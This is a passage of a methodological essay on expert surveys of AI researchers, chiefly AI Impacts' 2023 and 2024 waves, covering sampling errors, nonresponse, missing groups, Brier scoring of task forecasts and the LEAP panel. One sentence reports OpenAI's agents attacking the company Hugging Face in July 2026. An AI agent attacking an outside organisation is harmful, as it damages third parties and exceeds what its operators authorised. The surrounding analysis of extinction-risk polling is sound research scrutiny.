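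This is coverage error that the pollsters found after the fact. Portfolio mentions it in a short note on methods, without explaining how the mistake happened, how AI Impacts spotted it or whether removing those people changed any result. AI Impacts' own summary of the results gives only the figure of 1,580. (It also calls the 2024 wave the largest survey of AI researchers "at the time", although the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023. The phrase was true of the 2023 wave and was probably carried over.)

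The survey team may have made mistakes when matching authors' names to email addresses, a process that AI Impacts says has had many minor variations over the years. A wrong address might belong to a namesake who knows nothing about AI. The team might also have used a wrong list, such as authors from another year, but those extra people would be AI researchers much like the intended ones and would hardly affect the results. Checking the mailing list against the list of authors would catch every wrong address, whereas asking respondents whether they had published at one of the venues would catch only those who answered, and would rely on their memories.

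### What the removal could have changed

The 10% response rate is 2,052 divided by 19,874, so it includes the mistaken invitees in both numbers. The rate among real authors could be as low as

1,580 / (19,874 − 472) = 8.1%,

if everyone invited by mistake answered. That is very unlikely. If they were half as likely to answer as real authors, the authors' rate would be (1,580 + 2 × 472) / 19,874, or 12.7%, and about half of the apparent fall from 15% in 2023 would come from the bad addresses.

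The removal could also have decided the headline. Of the 1,580 people AI Impacts kept, 1,489 answered one of the three extinction questions, and 51% of those, about 759 people, gave 10% or more. If the removed people answered at the same rate, they supplied about 445 further answers. Keeping them would have made 1,934 answers, and for half of these to be 10% or more, the removed group would have had to contribute

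967 − 759 = 208

of them, or 47% of its 445. So if the people invited by mistake were even five points less worried than the authors, leaving them in would have pulled the combined median below 10%.

People outside the target population should still be excluded, whatever they think. But when a clean-up removes 23% of the answers and the median is this close to a boundary, readers need assurance that the team chose the exclusion rule without looking at its effect. Publishing the main results with and without the 472 would show how much the rule changes them.

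### From 5% to 10%

The doubling of the median for the general extinction question looks dramatic, but other measures moved much less.

| Measure | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Median, general extinction question | 5% | 10% |
| Mean, general extinction question | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Mean, all three extinction questions | 16.6% | 18.2% |
| Share giving 10% or more, all three questions | 44–50% | 51% |
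| Share most optimistic about slower AI progress | 35% | 34% |
| Share most optimistic about much slower progress | 5% | 9% |

The 16.6% is the average of the three 2023 means, weighted by the number of answers. The 44–50% is a range because the published figures determine the exact share only for the question about losing control.

Answers cluster at 5 and 10, so the median exaggerates small shifts. The mean, which doesn't have this problem, rose 1.6 points across the three questions. That is about twice the standard error, which is 0.8 if the answers were as spread out in 2024 as in 2023. Chance variation in sampling is therefore an unlikely but possible explanation. The comparison also assumes that AI Impacts divided respondents among the three questions in similar proportions in both waves.

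Even if the answers did rise slightly, researchers may not have changed their minds, because each wave went to a different year's authors and a different mix of them may have answered. The comparison between 2023 and 2024 is still cleaner than the one between 2022 and 2023, because the list of venues stayed the same, whereas AI Impacts had gone from two venues to six the year before.

The odds that a respondent gave 10% or more were 0.51/0.49 in 2024 and at least 0.44/0.56 in 2023, so they grew by a factor of 1.3 at most. An equally small increase in worried researchers' willingness to answer, relative to everyone else's, would account for the entire rise. Publicity could have caused such an increase. In January 2024 the press ran headlines that Scientific American described as variations on a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, so researchers invited that December were more likely to know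 what the survey was famous for. But the publicity could also have put off as many worried researchers as it attracted.

The other answers give little sign that the sample was full of worried people. Asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace and 34% a slower one. The group choosing slower had not grown since 2023, although more of its members now wanted "much slower". When rating scenarios for the next thirty years, 83% of respondents called the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, a substantial or extreme concern, while only 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. If the sample had been full of people who came to warn about extinction, it would probably have ranked these concerns differently.

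### Asking the same people again

Fresh samples can't separate people changing their minds from people being replaced. Suppose that a share w of the authors in one wave's sampling frame are also in the next one's, and that the two frames are the same size. The change in the worried share of the whole frame is then

w × (S₂ − S₁) + (1 − w) × (N − L),

where S₁ and S₂ are the worried shares among those who stay, before and after, N is the share among newcomers and L the share among those who have left. If 40% stay and none of them change their minds, but newcomers are 10 points more likely to be worried than the people they replace, the total rises by 6 points. That is about the largest rise the 2024 figures allow.

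Recontacting the same people prevents differences between samples from being mistaken for changes of opinion. When Zhang and colleagues did this in 2019, the recontacted group's HLMI date moved from 2062 to 2076, while the fresh sample's stayed close to the 2016 result. The fresh samples alone would have suggested that little had changed. But the recontacted group was small and the fresh sample was asked an easier question, so the two results may not conflict.

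A panel of this kind needs fewer people than fresh samples do, because each person's answer is compared with their own earlier one. If a share d of n repeat respondents cross the 10% line in either direction, the margin of error for the net change is about 1.96 × √(d/n). If a fifth of 300 people cross the line, the margin is 5 points, compared with 8 points for two fresh samples of 300 each.

Panels lose members, perhaps for reasons connected with their opinions, and those who remain grow older and more senior while newcomers enter the field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points to the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel as a way to track how individuals change their views, but that panel can't show what the newest authors in ESPAI's sample think. The best design would combine a fresh sample with a recontacted group, and AI Impacts may already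 have the data. Many researchers publish at these venues year after year, so some presumably answered in both 2023 and 2024. If the survey's privacy promises allow matching, comparing their two answers would take almost no extra work.

The same review leaves open whether the shift to earlier HLMI dates reflects real updating or an old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. The 2024 date, 18 years ahead, falls within that range, but a constant habit cannot explain why the wait fell from 45 years in 2016.

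### Researchers at AI companies

Correcting the mailing list doesn't add people the survey was never designed to invite. AI Impacts raises this caveat about staff at the frontier companies (those building the most advanced models), which now publish less at the six venues. Someone whose work stays inside OpenAI gets no invitation, so payment and reminders can't get them to take part.

Frontier staff who do get an invitation may also be less likely to reply. In 2023, industry researchers responded at 61% of the average rate. If frontier staff are half as likely as other researchers to be in the sampling frame and respond at that rate, they have about 30% of their proper weight in the results.

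The effect on the risk figures is uncertain. Many of the company researchers who speak publicly give high numbers. Besides Nanda and Irving, they include Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI with human values at Anthropic. He puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, claimed that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by 2030. If he is right about his former colleagues, their absence from ESPAI makes its risk estimates too low.

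But an engineer who thinks the danger is negligible has no reason to resign over it, and journalists have little reason to quote her. Pay may also bias what lab employees say. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, whom Palisade interviewed, encourages viewers to be suspicious of her because the lab pays her, SMARTmania reports. In ESPAI 2023, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in both industry and academia, which suggests no difference, but "industry" covers far more companies than the few at the frontier.

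The omission can't greatly change a count of opinion, because frontier staff are a minority of the field. Suppose they make up 10% of AI researchers and are entirely missing. If all of them would give a risk of 10% or more, the share giving that answer rises from 51% to 56%, and if none would, it falls to 46%. The omission may matter more for a forecast, because these researchers work with models before anyone outside sees them. A few hundred of their answers could improve a forecast more than their share of the field implies.

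Surveys that choose experts in another way can also include few people from frontier companies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's feedback between them. Nearly all of its 272 participants had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Of those who gave their type of employer, 45% worked at universities and only 4%, or nine people, worked at a frontier company. Nobody knows what a fair share would be, but nine people are too few to represent the companies.

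### Ethics conferences

Margaret Mitchell has criticized ESPAI for leaving out AI-ethics venues such as FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. This omission probably skews the results the other way. Researchers in that field mostly study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and surveillance, and some prominent ones regard talk of extinction as a distraction. Adding them would probably lower the extinction figures and raise concern about inequality, but this is a guess based on what they write about, since nobody has put ESPAI's questions to a sample of FAccT authors.

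Including ethics venues would add relatively few people. If they added 1,000 authors to a frame of 19,874, and every one of them put the risk below 10%, the share giving 10% or more would fall from 51% to 48.6%. That would bring the median below 10%, but only because it is already so close to that threshold. Some ethics researchers also publish at NeurIPS or AAAI, so they are already in the frame.

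Whether they belong there depends on the poll's purpose, as it did with Müller and Bostrom's four groups. ESPAI asks both when machines will be able to do particular tasks and what AI will do to society. Someone who studies how police use face recognition may have no special insight into when machines will be able to do surgery, but she is at least as qualified as the average machine-learning author to judge AI's effects on society.

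### Twenty-one months

The 2023 wave went out in October, and Grace and colleagues posted the preprint on 5 January 2024. The 2024 results took about 21 months. In July 2025, AlexChalk asked on the Effective Altruism Forum for something newer than the 2023 data (*AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*), and Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. Her FAQ still listed them as "coming soon" that October.

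Other researchers had to use the older answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared the median risk estimate of a Harvard event's audience, about 50%, with the 5% median from ESPAI's 2023 survey. It listed the more than two years between the polls as one possible reason for the difference. By then AI Impacts had held answers from December 2024 for over a year. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, which came out after the 2024 results, also uses the 1,321 human answers from 2023 as its benchmark. The models' median of 10% equals the 2024 median and is twice the 2023 median.

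Researchers' opinions can change a lot in 21 months. The even-odds HLMI date moved 13 years earlier in the roughly 15 months between the 2022 and 2023 waves, and five years earlier in the 14 months before the 2024 wave. The 2042 date could therefore be a decade off as a description of what researchers thought in September 2026. The evidence can also change while a survey is open. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that opened on 20 April 2026 and asked about the length of software task that AI can complete with 80% reliability. On 8 May, while people were still answering, the research organisation METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its measurements, so early and late respondents were working from different data.

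In the much more recent Cybernews poll of October 2026, 66% of respondents thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, Playtech reports. The poll had only 103 respondents, it is unclear how they were recruited, and its definition of AGI was easier to meet. It therefore can't show how far the views of ESPAI's population have moved since 2024, but it is a reason not to treat the 2042 estimate as current.

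The delay has one advantage, which is that ESPAI's respondents answered long before OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 and before Coxon's resignation set off widespread alarm that September. Their worry can't be a reaction to either event, and Portfolio uses this well to argue that the fear is not new.

Early commentary on the results, including Hanania's and Portfolio's, has focused more on what the numbers mean than on the sample. Neither discusses how readers could confuse ESPAI's 10% with Hubinger's 10%, which reached the public in the same month. Hubinger's figure is his own estimate of extinction within ten years, while ESPAI's is a median that also covers disempowerment and has no deadline.

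## Checking the forecasts that can already be scored

Once a forecast has come due, anyone can compare it with what happened, and it no longer matters much whether the forecaster belonged to a representative sample. ESPAI's HLMI and extinction forecasts are far from due. But every wave has also asked about narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, and some of the predicted dates have passed.

### The Brier score

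Forecasting researchers often grade probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. If pᵢ is the stated chance of event i, and oᵢ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, the score for N forecasts is

((p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (p_N − o_N)²) / N.

Zero is perfect. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random gets 0.33 on average.

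For a worked example, take three of the 2016 forecasts that Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked. As he rounded them, they gave AI a 90% chance of being able to win the World Series of Poker by early 2023, a 50% chance of folding laundry as well as people, and a 10% chance of transcribing speech as well as people. He judged that AI had managed poker and transcription but not laundry. The scores are

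(0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81,

which average 0.36. The 50% forecast would have scored 0.25 either way, while the single confident miss supplies three quarters of the total.

### The 2016 task forecasts

Patrick Levermore, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, scored the 2016 wave's forecasts for all 32 narrow tasks, and AI Impacts published the result on its site. He used the median dates from the half of the sample that was given fixed probabilities and asked for years. ESPAI calls a task feasible if a well-resourced lab could do it within a year, so he compared the forecasts for early 2022, 5.5 years after the survey, with what labs had publicly achieved by February 2023.

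The forecasts implied that about nine tasks would be feasible, and Levermore judged that ten were. The ten included writing good Python code, making a video from a photograph and answering factual questions better than experts. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.21, and he concluded that the surveyed experts had done fairly well.

The surveyed researchers got the overall pace about right. But someone who knew only that ten of the 32 tasks would succeed, and so gave each a 31% chance, would have scored 0.215. Nobody knew that share in 2016, so this is a harsh comparison, but it shows that knowing which tasks would come first contributed little to the researchers' score.

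Levermore also tested whether different forecasts would have done better. Moving every date 1.5 times further away gave a score of 0.27, and moving every date 1.5 times closer gave 0.29. Much of that gap comes from rounding. He treated forecasts between the 10% and 50% dates as 10%, and his 0.27 can be reproduced from his table only if any chance below 10% counts as zero. Drawing straight lines between the stated points gives 0.22 for the actual forecasts, 0.23 for the later ones and 0.25 for the earlier ones. With 32 tasks, differences that small could easily be luck.

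Levermore left out the fixed-years half because its shortest period, ten years, had not passed. Since that format usually produces later dates, a reader of his post expected it to score worse. Levermore doubted that the effect was so consistent. In ten tasks he sampled, the fixed-years answers were later for five, the same for three and earlier for two.

The reader suggested estimating the missing chances by assuming a constant risk each year. For a top-forty song, the fixed-years group gave a 27.5% chance within ten years, compared with 50% in the other group. Under constant risk, the chance within 5.5 years is

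1 − (1 − 0.275)^(5.5/10) = 16%,

slightly above the 14% that a straight line gives for the fixed-probabilities group. So on this task the fixed-years answers need not have done worse by 2023, although the reader admitted that constant risk wasn't a very realistic assumption.

The ten-year forecast period ended in mid-2026, so the assumption is no longer necessary. If AI could write a top-forty song by then, the 27.5% forecast scores 0.53. If it couldn't, that forecast scores 0.08. The 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. Across many tasks with this pair of forecasts, the fixed-years answers (27.5%) would have the better average score if fewer than about 39% of the tasks had become feasible.

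### Who decides that a task is done

Levermore was 90% confident that between 7 and 15 tasks had been completed. This uncertainty affects the Brier score more than the rounding does. If all the tasks in doubt had a 10% forecast, the score could be anywhere from 0.14, which is good, to 0.34, which is worse than random guessing.

Levermore's own revision shows how this happens. His first version gave a score of 0.19, which rose to 0.21 after he changed his verdicts on whether AI could win at StarCraft and whether it could concisely explain its game play. The StarCraft forecast was 50%, so changing that verdict couldn't affect the score. The whole rise came from his new verdict that AI could explain its play.

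That decision takes some knowledge of both games and AI. A commenter on the forum copy of Levermore's post had planned to count the task as done, partly because of a Meta program that negotiates with people in the board game Diplomacy. The commenter had also played chess against ChatGPT, which explained all its moves until it started making impossible ones. Judging whether those were explanations or just plausible chess talk requires understanding how such a program chooses a move.

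Other verdicts only require applying a clear rule. OpenAI seemed to have finished developing GPT-4 by February 2023, but the scoring criteria required public disclosure by then. In a reply to comments on the scoring, the writer, apparently Levermore, therefore declined to count what the model could do.

The word "feasible" makes it especially hard to conclude that a milestone has not been met. If no lab has built a robot that can beat a human in a 5 km race, labs may be unable to build one, or they may not have tried. A judge has to estimate whether the best labs could do it within a year if they tried.

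People who score their own forecasts run into the same difficulty. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) reports a Brier score of 0.22 for the 2017 predictions of Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. Before settling the ambiguous ones, Brundage asked Sebastian Ruder for help with transfer learning (reusing what a system learned on one task for another) and Marc Bellemare for help with Atari games. His forecasts were most accurate in areas he knew well or where he could extrapolate from numbers.

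### The 2023 forecasts so far

In 2023, respondents gave even odds that AI could prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals by 2045. They gave even odds that it could solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by 2050. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives the date from the 2024 wave as about 2054.

Both forecasts look decades too late if OpenAI's recent claims hold up. In September 2026 it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the six Millennium problems then unsolved, and by October it claimed to have solved hundreds of other open problems. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, cautions that nobody has formally validated the Navier–Stokes result and that doing so could take several years. The journal forecast could be settled sooner because it requires only theorems that referees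 at top mathematics journals would accept, though someone would still have to establish how much of the work people had done.

A respondent who gives even odds by 2050 also gives some chance to 2026, so even a confirmed proof wouldn't refute these forecasts outright. The Brier score depends on that smaller probability. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%, so his forecast scores 0.86 if the proof holds. The two maths forecasts also depend on much the same abilities, so missing both is closer to one mistake than to two.

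The survey's forecast gave AI an even chance of being able to replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper by 2035, and it is much harder to tell whether that forecast is on track. A judge would have to choose the paper, decide whether the AI may see the original code, and say how closely the results must match. Rerunning released code can be trivial, but even a good researcher can fail to rebuild an experiment from the text alone. A success rate on a set of papers would therefore be of little use unless the judge knew which kind of replication it measured.

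Some forecasts take less expertise to score. Respondents also gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could write a song indistinguishable from a new one by a popular musician. A blind listening test could settle whether it can, and a survey methodologist would be well qualified to run one.

A much larger test will be possible by the end of 2033, when the even-odds dates for at least 33 of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey will have passed. The exact number is unclear because Grace and colleagues write that all but four tasks had at least even odds of becoming feasible within ten years, but then list six exceptions.

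### The LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) began in June 2025, asks more questions that resolve within a year or two. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, chosen because policymakers would be likely to consult them: highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at frontier companies and policy specialists. The experts answer a new set of questions every month and explain their reasoning in writing. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey, compared with 16 for ESPAI. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public serve as comparison groups.

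A hand-picked panel can't show how common an opinion is among AI researchers. But because the same people keep answering, FRI can find out who was right and what those people believe about other questions. The choice of experts may also matter less than one would expect, since Murphy and colleagues found only small and rarely significant differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. (Open Philanthropy, which has funded AI Impacts, also supported LEAP, so the panel doesn't answer the complaint about who pays for these polls.)

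FRI's early results suggest that experts have been too cautious in their forecasts about AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The table also includes one question from FRI's 2022 tournament.

| Question | Experts' forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 (tournament) | 8.6% chance | AI achieved it in July 2025 |
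| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by 2030 (LEAP) | 75% | 94% by September 2026, according to Todd |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of programming problems, in 2026 (LEAP) | 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest software task that AI completes with 80% success by the end of 2026, in human working time (LEAP) | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |

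The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded from the programming result that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. The result is weaker evidence than it looks because, as a reader commented, the test set had 15 problems, of which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five, while a forecast of 14% amounts to about two. Todd, who sits on the panel, reports a score of 53% by the end of 2025, perhaps from a different set of problems. The conclusion is stronger than this one result because several benchmarks support it.

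The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 tournament questions that have resolved. Superforecasters did worse than experts on four AI questions, giving the actual results an average chance of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from the experts. Neither group underestimated every technology, since both expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple extrapolation of past trends.

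People who chose to take part because they follow AI closely have done better on some benchmarks. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, analysed forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, most of whom came through the newsletter and social media posts of the website AI Digest. This sample was highly self-selected, but its forecasts were close on most of the benchmarks. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasts were too high on one programming benchmark and 20 points too low on one cybersecurity benchmark.

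### LEAP's timelines

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

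The 2050 date is therefore conditional. Multiplying by 0.8 gives an overall chance of 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% around 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but it is about 15 years later than ESPAI 2024's date for HLMI, even though HLMI must also do physical work and cost less than human workers. LEAP's requirement that panellists agree may make its date somewhat later, since a majority could take years to accept that AGI had arrived.

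Asking panellists to predict the panel's own judgement has already led to one reporting error. FRI first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the question asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match to reality. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 23%. FRI revised the report after criticism, and a comment on *Introducing LEAP* credits a blogger called titotal with a full account of the error.

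Surveying the same panel repeatedly makes changes of opinion easier to see. In the first and eighth waves, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. This comparison leaves out about a third of the original panel.

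### From tasks to HLMI and extinction

HLMI requires every task, so it arrives with the last one. If T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ are the dates when machines master each task, the HLMI date is

max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ).

The fact that theorem-proving came twenty years early brings this date forward only if it is evidence that the slowest tasks will also come sooner. It might be, if the methods that worked for maths also work elsewhere. But not all abilities have arrived early. In early 2023, Levermore thought that AI was ahead of the 2016 forecasts in text generation and coding but behind them in game playing and robotics.

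Respondents' answers suggest that they don't base their HLMI dates on their task dates. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for the 32 repeated tasks moved only one year earlier on average, while the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier. In 2024 the HLMI date moved another five years earlier, while the date for solving a Millennium problem moved about four years later. The accuracy of the task forecasts would therefore be only weak evidence for or against the HLMI date.

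Short-term accuracy also hasn't shown whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the AI Digest survey, which used ESPAI's definition of HLMI, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the events of 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of existential risk. Participants' accuracy differed little, which would make any real connection hard to detect. Still, these data don't support dismissing high or low risk estimates on the grounds that good forecasters disagree with them.

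Extinction forecasts are even harder to score. Suppose one person gives a 5% chance of extinction within a century and another gives 0.5%. If humanity survives, as both thought likely, their Brier scores will be 0.0025 and 0.000025, which are both nearly perfect. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. We would need many comparable cases to tell which number was better calibrated, and we have only one.

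Conditional forecasts are also harder to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports LEAP experts' forecasts of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The median expert puts the chance at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. At most one of those conditions will be met, so at least one of the forecasts can never be tested.

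Forecasts of smaller disasters would make a better test. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, with half of that probability falling before 2035. Panellists who forecast such events accurately might deserve more trust about larger ones, but Levermore found no evidence either way on whether good short-term forecasters are also good long-term forecasters.

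## What a methodologist can judge without knowing machine learning

A critic who knows surveys but not AI can find most faults in these polls other than wrong forecasts, and can often measure them, but usually can't say what the right answer would have been. Deciding whether a forecast has come true takes some knowledge of AI, because someone has to judge whether a machine can really do the task.

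| Fault | What design and data show on their own | What takes other knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Whom the pollsters could have invited and how much each group counts, as with Müller and Bostrom's AGI audience | Who is missing from a list that looks complete, and which group has better judgement |
| Nonresponse | Worst-case bounds, and how much keener worried people would have to be (ESPAI 2023) | Whether worried or dismissive researchers avoid such polls |
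| Wording | That two versions of a question get different answers (HLMI and FAOL) | Whether the two versions ask about the same thing |
| Number format | That the answers move with the format (the Forecasting Research Institute's public sample) | Which answer is closer to the real risk |
| Aggregation | How far each choice moves the result (Adamczewski's reanalysis) | Whether the people with unusual answers know something |

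Little of the missing knowledge is about machine learning. For nonresponse, a methodologist can calculate the bounds of 9% and 94% for ESPAI 2023 from the response rate and the answers alone. She can also calculate that the majority who answered 5% or more, which produced the 5% median, would vanish if worried researchers were 1.37 times as likely to respond as the rest. Whether the true ratio is above or below 1.37 depends on which researchers ignore survey invitations. She can investigate that as she would among dentists, by paying a random half of them to respond or comparing early answers with late ones. Insiders' hunches are a poor substitute. When people argued online about the 2023 results, both sides appealed to their impressions of the field and reached opposite conclusions.

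A missing group is harder to spot from outside. The six venues seem thorough to anyone who doesn't know that the frontier companies now publish less there, or that AI ethics has its own leading conferences. Margaret Mitchell named two of these, FAccT and AIES, to Scientific American. An insider could explain these gaps in one conversation, and the methodologist could then work out how much the missing people could change the result. However, deciding whether the AGI audience or the most-cited authors are better judges requires a view of how AI works, at least until enough forecasts have come due to compare the two groups' records.

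Whether a methodologist can judge inconsistencies between differently worded questions without knowing machine learning depends on the questions being compared. Respondents as a group gave a higher chance to extinction through loss of control of AI than to extinction through AI advances of any kind, which is wrong whatever AI turns out to be like. Calling the gap between HLMI and FAOL an inconsistency also requires assuming that machines able to do every task in an occupation can do the occupation. A labour economist or a hospital manager is better placed to judge that assumption than a machine-learning researcher.

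The survey's wording suggests that an occupation is itself a task, because AI Impacts describes machines doing a whole occupation as machines that "carry out the task". On that reading, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) includes full automation of labor (FAOL), so a later date for FAOL makes no sense. But Grace and colleagues concede that this premise is debatable, so a careful critic would say only that the answers are inconsistent if occupations count as tasks.

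Knowing machine learning would also do little to settle the argument about number formats. Pollsters can test which format gives better answers about lightning and bee stings without knowing anything about AI. Those tests wouldn't show whether 2% or 1 in 30 million is closer to the real chance of extinction from AI, and the experts can't settle that either, because they disagree so widely. Hanania describes a 2022 chart on which their estimates for extinction by 2100 run from 0.1% to 100%.

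Adamczewski is mostly less confident in his changes the more they depend on outside knowledge. He is surest about publishing the spread of answers, which is an improvement whatever one thinks about AI. Merging HLMI with FAOL requires a view on tasks and occupations. He is least certain about switching to the median, which requires a view on whether the minority who expect early automation know something that others don't.

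### Which criticisms are epistemic trespassing

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) calls an expert an epistemic trespasser if she passes judgement in a field where she lacks the evidence or the skill to interpret it. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer.

Trespassing is easier to miss when a question requires expertise from two fields. Ballantyne calls such questions hybridized. "What share of authors at the six venues would put the risk at 5% or more?" is a question for survey research alone. "How much should ESPAI change anyone's mind about when HLMI will arrive?" is hybridized, because the answer depends both on how well the poll captured researchers' opinions and on how good those opinions are as evidence. Ballantyne thinks that people facing hybridized questions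 usually have two reasonable options. They can acquire the other field's expertise, or they can give confident answers only to narrower questions that their own field can settle.

Ballantyne also counts conditional claims as part of an expert's own field. A methodologist who writes "if worried authors were twice as likely to answer, the true share is 41%" stays within her field, because she hasn't said whether they were. Most of the useful criticism of ESPAI can take this form. Pointing out contradictions usually doesn't require expertise in the subject either. He notes that Socrates could show that eminent Athenians held inconsistent opinions without necessarily being an expert in their subjects.

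By this standard, few of the published criticisms make claims that require expertise in machine learning. Mathias Sundin's figure of 4% for the response rate was a survey-research error that knowledge of AI would not have prevented. Critics go beyond survey methodology when they conclude from the response rate that the 2047 date is too early or that a 5% risk is absurd.

Some of the critics are AI researchers who make claims about survey methodology, which is outside their field. Thomas Dietterich, for example, argued in Scientific American that the framing of the extinction questions inherently promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity. This is a claim about how questionnaires affect people, and a survey experiment could test it. According to AI Impacts, half of the respondents in 2023 answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation before seeing any mention of extinction.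 Comparing their later answers with the other half's would be a first step.

Experts who judge work outside their field often reply that their skills carry over. Ballantyne is sceptical, but he describes a study in which they did, in part. The psychologist Samuel Wineburg asked historians and high-school students to explain the Battle of Lexington from conflicting documents. Specialists in American history did best, but the historians as a group, including some trained in other areas, did better than the students. Survey skills probably carry over to polls of AI researchers about as well, but they can also mislead, as they did the commenter who expected a 70% response rate from a poll of busy strangers.

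Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers with relevant skills and evidence have a good defence more often than most philosophers have recognised, provided that they also know how and to whom to defer. That condition is hard to meet here, because a methodologist who wants to defer to AI researchers about AI first has to know what they think, which the poll was meant to find out. The poll shows her that they disagree. Even if she retrained in machine learning, she might not know whom to believe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

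If Ballantyne's argument applies to the critics, it also applies to ESPAI's respondents. Whether AI will wipe out or disempower humanity depends on politics, economics and war as well as on machine learning, and the respondents have no known record of good forecasts about any of those. In their defence, Ballantyne objects to confident opinions, and a researcher who answers 10% rather than 0% or 100% leaves some room for being wrong.

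Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a newsletter post about Ballantyne's essay, objects that somebody has to define the boundaries of expertise. The objection has some force for AI, because machine-learning researchers are only one of several groups with a claim to know what AI will do to society.

### Undercutting a poll and contradicting it

In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock distinguishes two ways of defeating an argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is only a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. Suppose an ornithologist, Herbert, says that not all swans are white, and a reliable friend says Herbert is incompetent. The friend's claim undercuts Herbert's testimony but gives no reason to think that all swans are white, since Herbert could be right by accident.

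Sturgeon, in *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar*, has an example with a poll. A pollster asks 1,000 Texans how they will vote, and 87% say Republican. She then comes to believe that they chose their answers by flipping coins. She has lost her reason to think that 87% of Texans will vote Republican, but she hasn't gained a reason to think that they won't. (Sturgeon disagrees with Pollock about why undercutting works, but not that it happens. A methodologist might add that 1,000 fair coins would practically never produce 87%, so the pollster should doubt the story about the coins.)

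Nearly all of the faults in the AI polls weaken the polls as evidence without showing that AI is distant or safe, and so leave the reader to rely on whatever other evidence she has. Critics often claim more in their headlines. In his title, Sundin claimed that 50% of AI researchers *don't* believe there is a 10% risk, although he argued that too few people had answered to tell. *Scientific American*'s headline was "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks", but nobody can know that a survey exaggerates the risks without knowing roughly how big they are.

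*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports central estimates in the 2030s from prediction markets and from models based on trends in computing power, though their targets differ from HLMI. A reader who trusts those methods and rejects ESPAI 2023 might expect human-level AI sooner than before.

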